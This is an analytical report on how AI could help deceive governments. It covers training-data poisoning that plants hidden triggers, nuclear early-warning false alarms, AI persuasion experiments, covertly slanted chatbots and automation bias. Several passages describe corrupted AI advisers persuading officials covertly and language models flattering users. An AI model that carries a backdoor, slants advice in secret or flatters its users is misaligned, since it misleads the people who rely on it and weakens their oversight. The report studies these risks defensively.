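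Tampering with training data takes less material than many people had assumed. Alexandra Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that larger models did not need more. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, which would not mislead an official. Planting a specific false belief that survives later training and appears at the right moment is harder, and they did not attempt it. There seems to be no public case in which planted training text changed a government's decision.

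### What could replace the decrypts

The game with two real sites shows roughly how much feedback helps. Suppose the attacker thinks *q*, the chance that the defender believes the story, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Without feedback, the misleading story and the phantom site each work 60 per cent of the time on average. An attacker who can find out the true value will use the misleading story when *q* is 0.9, succeeding 90 per cent of the time, and the phantom site when it is 0.3, succeeding 55 per cent of the time. His average success rate is then 72.5 per cent. To gain as much through better forgery alone, he would have to raise the average chance of belief from 60 to 72.5 per cent.

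Impersonation can supply some of this, because an impostor can ask for it. Matulionis told the false Umerov that Lithuania did not hold Ukraine responsible for drones entering its airspace, and that Russia might use such incidents for provocations. If Russia had hoped that the drones would turn Lithuania against Ukraine, it would have learned from this that the attempt was failing. Dokos explained that Greece had elections in a few months and that another stray Ukrainian drone could cause the government serious trouble. This is closer to information about Greece's pressure points than to feedback, but a planner would want it too.

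The answers an impostor gets are less useful than a decrypted message. Hitler's remarks to the Japanese ambassador were valuable because the ambassador reported them in a cipher he thought secure. An adviser who is being polite to an ally may not say what his government thinks, and one who has recognised the impostor can lie to him. The callers also quickly lose the source if they publish the recording. The false Umerov had suggested regular Zoom meetings between Ukrainian representatives and the advisers of the Baltic presidents. If the Lithuanians had agreed without checking, he would have had a regular way to pass on false stories and hear the reactions. A foreign service that wanted such a channel would keep the recordings secret, so nobody can say whether one exists.

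Public reactions are easier to collect. Software can track within an hour how millions of people respond to a forged video, which gives good feedback to a campaign aimed at voters. Egypt's planners did something similar in 1973 by reading the Israeli press. But a deceiver can learn very little about what a head of military intelligence believes from how many people share a video.

A deceiver could also use a language model to simulate the target and predict his reactions. This would help with drafting but would not provide feedback, because the predictions would be based only on what the target has said and done in the past. Even while reading Hitler's real messages, the Allies wrongly believed that their deception was keeping his troops in Norway, and a simulated Hitler would not have revealed the mistake either.

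The closest modern equivalent of the decrypts would be the questions that officials type into their own AI systems. A minister who asks on Monday whether an exercise could hide an invasion, and on Thursday how soon it will end, reveals how his opinion is changing. A deceiver who could read those questions would have feedback that the Allies rarely got, and would often have it within minutes. AI therefore makes access to officials' systems more valuable, but the deceiver would still have to gain that access by breaking into a government network or getting help from someone at the supplier.

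### Doubt about genuine evidence

In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that people with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* quotes his concern that this will weaken the United States' ability to "generate that unity of effort" needed to deter or defend against an attack. An unnamed counter-intelligence official went further and predicted that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. Bradley's warning extends naturally to the claim that doubt does more harm than any single fake, though he did not make that claim himself.

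Some arithmetic shows how it could be true. Suppose an official receives 1,000 genuine digital reports and 10 forged ones in a year. If she becomes suspicious enough to reject 80 per cent of the forgeries, but also rejects 5 per cent of the genuine reports, she avoids 8 forgeries and loses 50 genuine reports. Her suspicion does more harm than good unless believing a forgery is more than six times as harmful as losing a genuine report. A forgery that might start a war could easily be that harmful, but most others would not be.

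Some evidence suggests that the doubt is real. During the Iran war, X's chatbot, Grok, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister as deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was. Amateur investigators also used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic pictures. Dokos said after his call that he felt "you can no longer even trust your own eyes". Bradley's own evidence was weaker. He described fakes that his staff had made for pranks, which outsiders probably could not have recognised.

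In the known failures of 2026, though, officials were too trusting. Dokos was fooled by a face and Matulionis nearly was by a voice. The false report about the Chinese ship began in Bradley's own command, and officers prepared to board the ship because they didn't doubt the report enough. No government is publicly known to have rejected a true warning because it suspected AI, but such a case would be hard to recognise, since from outside it would look like any other missed warning.

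A case without AI better supports Bradley's point about unity. In the winter of 2021–22 the United States and Britain told their allies that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. French and German officials were slow to believe it, and some cited the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003 as a reason. The evidence was good this time, but Washington had to persuade people who remembered Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose claims about weapons had proved false.

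## Whether false evidence could pass a nuclear early-warning system

Washington had weeks to persuade its doubtful allies before the invasion of Ukraine, but a leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and cannot take back a strike. Forged or mistaken evidence could therefore do more harm in nuclear early warning than anywhere else in government. But the designers of missile-warning systems expected false alarms and gave officers several separate ways to check them.

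### How officers confirm a missile warning

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, and satellites can detect the hot exhaust with infrared sensors. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified documents, reports that American satellites in the 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning. Ground radars detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon. The large northern radars gave about 15 minutes' warning, and those watching for missiles launched from submarines near the coast gave three to seven.

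Infrared sensors and radars make different mistakes. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have made that mistake. The two sensors are independent as long as their data stay separate until people compare them. American officers call the practice of waiting for both to confirm an attack "dual phenomenology".

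*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs how the US early-warning system worked around 1980. NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every sensor and sent its analysis to three other command centres. Two belonged to the Pentagon and one to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. These centres also received some data directly from the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with part of the raw evidence.

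A possible threat led to a conference call. Officers held the lowest kind, a Missile Display Conference, 1,500 to 2,000 times a year, always because a sensor had picked up something real. Fewer than 100 of these events a year looked like possible threats to North America. A Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions such as launching airborne command posts. A Missile Attack Conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by 1980, and probably nobody has since.

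Ordinary events could start the second kind of call, the threat assessment conference. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, describes one from March 1980. The Soviet Union had launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but the area that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had taken part in a more frightening call the previous October. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a radar in Oregon had registered a space object as a missile, and Odom wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" before a submarine missile arrived.

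### The alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack had got into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, followed by the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns on nuclear risks, bomber crews boarded their aircraft and missile crews went on high alert. The alarm ended after six minutes because the satellites had not confirmed any missiles. The group's article *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that the radars had detected nothing either, and that some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm.

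Press reports blamed someone at NORAD for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted much longer. At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, the screen cleared, and the crews shut the engines down. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2.37 a Pentagon screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

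The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a Threat Assessment Conference at 2.49, although by one account every command post was already convinced that the data were false. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm ended after 33 minutes.

The sensors had worked properly. NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, to check that the line was working. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The fault recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again, although the call stayed at the lowest level this time. NORAD had changed its program to recognise a repeat, but *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to Carter, reports that the change did not identify the error at once.

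Accounts disagree about which alarm woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. Odom first told him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), the director of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. and the screens showed similar numbers of missiles.

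On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) explains that the system had mistaken sunlight among clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Soviet ground radars detected no missiles in the minutes that followed.

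In 1983, Petrov explained away evidence that contradicted his expectations, a habit Heuer warned analysts about. Doing so may have prevented a catastrophe, although the same habit had kept Israel from mobilising in 1973.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but its early flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear strike. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Specialists disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's staff took the alarm.

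The 1995 alarm seems to have gone further than the others, although no equipment had failed. In the earlier alarms the missiles did not exist, so a second sensor could contradict the first. In 1995 the rocket was real, so another radar would have confirmed it, but the operators needed to know what it was for.

Analysts also disagree about how close the alarms came to causing war. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured President Carter that the people reading the data would prevent any irreversible step. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, rejects the claim that the American alarms nearly led to war. The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured, because a simultaneous Soviet missile test or political crisis might have made officers more willing to believe what their screens showed. Both may be right, since the American alarms came when few people expected an attack and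 could have been more dangerous under other conditions. Podvig finds no good reason why officers took so long to end the alarm of 3 June, and concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything".

### What a second sensor is worth

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the second sensor and on the political situation. Suppose that, before any alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. An alarm is then 0.99/0.001 = 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. One alarm gives odds of about

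1/100,000 × 990 = 0.0099,

a probability of about 1 per cent. A second independent alarm raises the odds to about 9.8 to 1, or 91 per cent.

The table repeats the calculation for a crisis in which the chance of an attack is already 1 in 100 before any alarm.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, with no word from the other sensor | 1% | 91% |
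| One alarm, while the other sensor sees nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Two independent alarms | 91% | 99.99% |
| Two alarms that depend on one feed | 1% | 91% |

The second row roughly matches the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when screens showed an attack that the sensors had not detected. A second sensor that detects nothing almost rules out an attack in calm times, but in a crisis it still leaves a 9 per cent chance of one, which would worry most leaders.

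A forger would want the case in the last row. If both alarms come from one falsified feed, the second adds no evidence and the chance of attack in calm times is still 1 per cent, but officers who believe the sensors are independent will put it at 91 per cent.

This matters even if the sensors share only some causes of false alarms. If only one false alarm in ten comes from something they have in common, such as a piece of software, two alarms in calm times imply a 9 per cent chance of attack. If the common fault causes one false alarm in a hundred, the chance is 47 per cent, still about half what it would be with fully separate sensors.

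### Where AI is in use

Outsiders can only partly tell how much AI nuclear forces use, because the details are secret and "AI" can mean anything from fixed rules to language models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials. They believed that the United States already used older, rule-based AI to combine data for early warning, but could not tell whether it was considering generative models. Much of the American system was too old to run newer AI.

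More recent American statements differ in emphasis. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it mentions continuing work on AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. Both statements could be true if the nuclear command mostly uses AI to sort information.

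*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon unit's plan for missile warning that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources, and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

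Much less is public about China. Specialists at the 2025 workshop thought Washington and Beijing each assumed the other was bringing AI into its nuclear forces. A government that believes its enemy's early-warning system can trigger a launch automatically may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

### What the promises of human control cover

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, all five major nuclear powers except Russia had made similar political statements by 2025. The US defence act for 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the checks that a message comes from the command authorities, or "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

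These commitments mainly concern the order to launch and how forces carry it out. They do not specify what evidence a leader must see or how much of it may pass through an AI system first. A president who ordered a strike because of a false AI summary would still have kept the promise that a human decides. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) makes this objection using the false 2026 report about the Chinese ship, which also had humans in the loop.

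The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) asks what human control would mean for leaders who depend on AI assessments or have no time to question them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or a way to hold one another to it. It proposes a formal commitment by the nuclear powers and talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation.

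Perimeter, a launch system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, shows how little a human in the loop may be able to do. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a deep bunker could start a nuclear strike if contact with the leadership had failed and sensors had registered nuclear explosions. The officers would have had little information beyond what they got from the equipment.

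### Whether AI would catch errors or spread them

Messmer hopes that AI could analyse warning data faster than people can, and so leave leaders more time to decide. Some participants in the 2025 workshop feared that faster analysis might instead encourage everyone to decide faster. They also noted that governments can gain time in other ways, such as changing their nuclear doctrine.

On 3 June 1980, analysis was not what took the time. NORAD declared that there was no attack three minutes after the first false reading, and the alarm lasted another half-hour because the other centres did not act on the answer. Faster software at NORAD would have helped little. A program that looked for absurd readings might have helped more, since one screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed and nobody had reported an explosion. (That would not have needed AI. NORAD changed the format of its line-check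 message and added a check for errors.)

AI could also reduce false alarms, but the benefit depends on whether the sensors remain independent. Suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms in the earlier example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, without missing more attacks. If the two sensors remain independent, two alarms in calm times imply a 99.9 per cent chance of attack. If one AI system processes data from both and its errors affect both, two alarms imply only a 9 per cent chance. The original independent sensors gave 91 per cent, so the tenfold cut in false alarms does not make up for the loss of independence.

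Jones's rule about multiple channels gives a similar reason to keep the sensors separate. Podvig suggests imagining the screens of 1980 showing an AI system's assessment instead of the numbers. Duty officers could still have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its assessment. The danger is smaller if officers can still see each sensor's data.

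Such a system would also have little to learn from because, as Messmer points out, few data exist from nuclear crises. Sensors record many harmless launches every year but have never recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to use simulated attacks. The 1979 alarm came from a simulated attack, which a model trained on simulations might well have classified as real, because the simulation's designers had meant it to look real.

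### Forging a launch or misrepresenting an intention

There is no public case of anyone deliberately feeding false launch data into a nuclear warning system. In the 1979 accident, a realistic but false attack appeared on the screens of several command centres at once for six minutes, which is close to what a forger would want. To do the same today, a forger would also have to falsify the satellite and radar data, or break into whatever system combines the two.

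A deceiver would also need a motive. A nuclear power that faked evidence of its own attack would invite retaliation, so the likelier culprits are a third party that wants a war between two others, or an enemy that wants its victim to stop trusting the system. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the 1980 alarms in their *Report on Recent False Alerts* (1980). According to Podvig, they feared the second possibility, that an enemy might insert stray data to confuse the operators. This would be an ambiguity-increasing deception, and repeated alarms could produce the cry-wolf effect before a real attack. It would need much less skill than forging an attack convincingly.

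Leaders have misjudged each other's intentions far more often, usually without any tampering. In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened readiness. US intelligence analysts concluded in a 1984 estimate that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a presidential advisory board disagreed in 1990, writing that the United States might have inadvertently put relations "on a hair trigger". Historians still disagree about which assessment was right.

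Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues sent Moscow alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power and treated a low score as a sign of danger. Because the model assumed that a stronger America would attack, it could give an alarming result without any false sensor data.

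In the example above, moving from calm times to a crisis makes an attack about 1,000 times as likely before any alarm, and a second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990. Persuading a leader that the enemy is preparing to strike can therefore raise the leader's confidence that an alarm is real about as much as forging a second sensor's data. The deceiver could do this with leaks, fake documents or a distorted briefing, without tampering with the warning system. An accidental alarm might then be enough to convince the leader that an attack is under way.

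Such a coincidence is plausible. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. At that rate, a two-week crisis has about a 9 per cent chance of coinciding with at least one such fault, although officers would dismiss most of them within seconds. False warnings occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them at NORAD.

A false alarm can also give the other side real evidence of a threat. When American crews started their engines in response to one in 1980, a Soviet observer could have seen real preparations for war. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond with their own alert, and a defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Independent sensors cannot correct this kind of mistake, because they would all detect the same real engines.

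The record therefore suggests that a government is much more likely to misread an enemy's intentions than to be fooled by a forged launch. That record may be incomplete, since governments would probably keep a successful intrusion secret. Promises to keep humans in charge of launches do little to reduce the risk of a misreading. According to Scharre and Depp, the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for work such as planning and intelligence analysis, and intelligence analysts tell a president what an enemy intends.

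## Whether leaders and their staffs resist persuasion and machine advice

A deceiver who wants a president to misread an enemy's intentions can try to persuade the president directly or mislead the analysts and advisers who brief the president. Researchers have recently measured how well AI changes people's minds and how often people follow a machine's bad advice. Most of their participants were members of the public, who usually know less about the subject than officials do and have no staff to consult. Neither difference clearly makes officials much harder to mislead.

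### Open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In most of the experiments, a volunteer recruited online rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell volunteers whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated, so the researchers could measure how much the persuasion itself changed the ratings, which can't be measured from lists of past deceptions.

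The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years increased donations from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, compared with 21 pence for AI.

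AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Volunteers could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

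If this carries over to governments, AI would have less of an advantage with a president than with the president's staff. A president who reads a one-page summary limits the length of the argument, much as the experiment did. An analyst who questions a chatbot for 15 minutes has no such limit and gets about 37 checkable claims, which would take about three hours to check at five minutes each. Knowing the subject may not help much, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among the better-informed volunteers and 7.0 points among the less informed.

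When the researchers contacted the volunteers again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is some comfort to a government worried about slow changes in its officials' opinions, but Fortitude needed the Germans to believe its story for only a few weeks, and a deceiver in a nuclear crisis might need to be believed for only an hour.

### Hidden argument

A deceiver who has corrupted an AI adviser would probably want it to persuade covertly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, long enough to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the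 subject came up naturally. Meanwhile, another group used the ordinary chatbot, then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income after the eight weeks.

The eight weeks of hidden argument changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden argument had a just detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

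One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. This explains only part of the gap, because adjusting for the people who never got the message doubles the hidden effect but still leaves it at about a fifth of the open one. The chatbot's remarks naming basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open discussion. People in this group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

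Officials would ask a government's AI adviser about the enemy every day, so it would not have to raise the subject itself. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran on the same platform comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36. Comparisons between the two experiments are rough because the topics and questions differed, but they suggest that slanted answers work much better when the user has come to ask about the subject than when the chatbot has to bring it up.

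Velez and colleagues conclude that fears of covert persuasion by chatbots may be exaggerated. This seems right for voters. An intelligence officer who spends all day asking a chatbot about one country is in a different position, and the main experiment provides little evidence about such cases.

### Following wrong advice

Officials also need AI for questions of fact, such as whose aircraft is approaching. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

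People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these percentages combine good and bad advice, so they measure willingness to defer, not how often deferring led to a mistake. Participants also deferred 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. This is weak evidence about time pressure, since it can be sensible to rely more on advice when the task is harder.

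In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In rounds where participants could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to the AI system's wrong answer an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians.

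The researchers cautiously suggest that military training may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors in the statistical analysis, so something else about West Point or the people who go there may have mattered. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include those in which the AI system agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

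The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested. This adviser was just as likely to be wrong as the untested one, so the cadets were relying on its reputation. The researchers consider this a sign of well-judged trust, which it would be outside a laboratory. But a deceiver who had tampered with a well-tested system would benefit from the same trust.

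Experienced personnel may even favor human advice over AI advice. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) appears to describe the same study. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. Giving participants more detailed information removed the difference.

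This is the best evidence that soldiers do not simply approve whatever a machine recommends. But it compares trust in two sources, and neither account reports how often people approved a strike on the wrong target. Added detail could also help a deceiver, because if an explanation makes people more willing to accept a sound recommendation, an equally convincing explanation may make them more willing to accept a false one.

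Distrust of AI also protects people only when they know that AI is involved. An Israeli officer wary of a targeting system might still have believed the 2026 report about the Chinese ship, which looked like the work of a human analyst.

People have died both because crews trusted machines too much and because they trusted them too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents that killed three people in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft, partly because crews normally left the system on its automatic settings. The West Point paper cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after rejecting what the paper describes as the combat system's correct identification.

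### Experience and rank

Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This is plausible for people who see a system fail, but less so for people whose system nearly always works. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which the West Point paper quotes, people followed automation into error more often when it had been consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Five years with a good AI adviser would mostly give an official reasons not to check its advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on cases involving drivers, airliners and air-defence crews, and warns that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors.

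The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. Busy staff have little time for extra work, so the first finding is likely to apply to them.

The evidence on senior officers is limited to what they say and doesn't cover what they do. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer rated their trust in invented AI systems whose features varied at random. They trusted AI more when it was highly precise, left humans some control and was governed by international rules. Differences by rank were small. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering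 intelligence than for carrying out strikes, presumably because a mistake in intelligence seems less deadly.

Studies of politicians suggest that holding office does not remove ordinary biases. Joshua Kertzer (2022) pooled 162 comparisons of how elites and the public responded to the same experimental treatments, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other citizens to persist with a failing investment and to favor whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one.

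Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret evidence about public services. The politicians' existing attitudes distorted their reading of it, and giving them more evidence made the distortion worse. This fits Heuer's claim that extra information can strengthen a preconception. It also suggests that large numbers of claims from an AI system, which worked well on online volunteers, might fail to talk a committed politician out of a policy but could be very effective at keeping the politician committed to one.

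### Advice that agrees

AI models' default tendency to flatter users may help a deceiver who wants a leader to keep an existing belief. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who got flattering answers about a personal quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. Personal quarrels differ greatly from border crises, and newer models may flatter less. The result is still worrying for advice to leaders, who might also prefer flattering advice to better advice.

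Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that AI could make leaders overconfident in a nuclear crisis, for example by convincing them that a first strike would destroy more of an enemy's arsenal than it really would, and could reinforce leanings they already had. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but human advisers have done the same, as when Golikov's reports to Stalin in 1941 reached the conclusion that was safest for Golikov.

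A flattering AI adviser that many officials use may agree with each of them separately, whereas a flattering general usually flatters one superior, and a rival can gain by contradicting him. Two ministers who disagree about an enemy's intentions could both consult the AI before a meeting and both arrive more certain of their own views.

### One leader and a cabinet

The strongest reason to doubt that these experiments apply to governments is that officials seldom decide alone. Suppose nine ministers vote on a strike and each independently has a 40 per cent chance of supporting it, so the chance of a majority is about 27 per cent. If a deceiver raises one minister's chance by 21 percentage points, the effect of the open conversation in the American experiment, the chance of a majority rises only to about 32 per cent. If all nine consult the same corrupted adviser and each becomes 21 points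 more likely to support the strike, the chance of a majority rises to 75 per cent.

A cabinet therefore protects well against a deceiver who can reach only one member, but very little against one who reaches everybody through the same system. Group discussion may not correct the error. In three large experiments on foreign-policy choices, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) found that groups were about as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and that more diverse groups did no better.

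Staffs also protect leaders by controlling who reaches them, and rivals have an interest in exposing a bad argument. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers and point out that people may be harder to persuade when someone they know and trust gives competing advice.

Leaders may instead be more vulnerable than most people. They are easy to study because there are few of them and their speeches and interviews are on record, and they hear unusually little honest disagreement. Velez and colleagues used one general instruction for everyone who got the hidden arguments, but a foreign intelligence service could spend months preparing for a single minister, as Egypt's planners did for the Israeli leadership in 1973. People whose careers depend on the leader may then repeat whatever the leader has come to believe.

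These two arguments apply to different governments, and to the same government at different times. The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, so the argument that a manipulator would have to persuade a whole cabinet does not apply to that decision. It applies better to preparing for a war over several months, which many people have to agree to, some of whom will have their own sources of information.

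### The experiment nobody has reported

None of these studies tested serving officials who used a language model for their normal work while it occasionally gave them false or slanted answers. The West Point cadets judged aircraft in a few seconds, the voters chatted about whatever they liked, and the war college officers rated imaginary systems. A closer test would give intelligence staff an AI adviser for several weeks of a realistic exercise, let them come to rely on it, and then have it misstate something important. Some teams would get the same false report from a human analyst. The researchers would record whether anyone caught the error, whether it got through review, and whether it changed the commander's decision.

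Armed forces already run exercises that could test this resistance, and classified tests may exist. There is little public sign of interest in such tests. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI affects its users, and a former senior officer blamed the rush to deploy AI.

Such a test would also need about 435 people in each group to reliably tell a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, if each person made one decision. The world has fewer than half that many heads of government, so any firm result will be about their staffs.

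## Which defences against deception have worked and what suspicion costs

Staffs also have to operate most of the defences against deception, since leaders rarely have time to examine the evidence themselves. Most of the theory concerns better ways of thinking about the evidence, but checking it against something the deceiver does not control has worked better.

### Heuer's remedies

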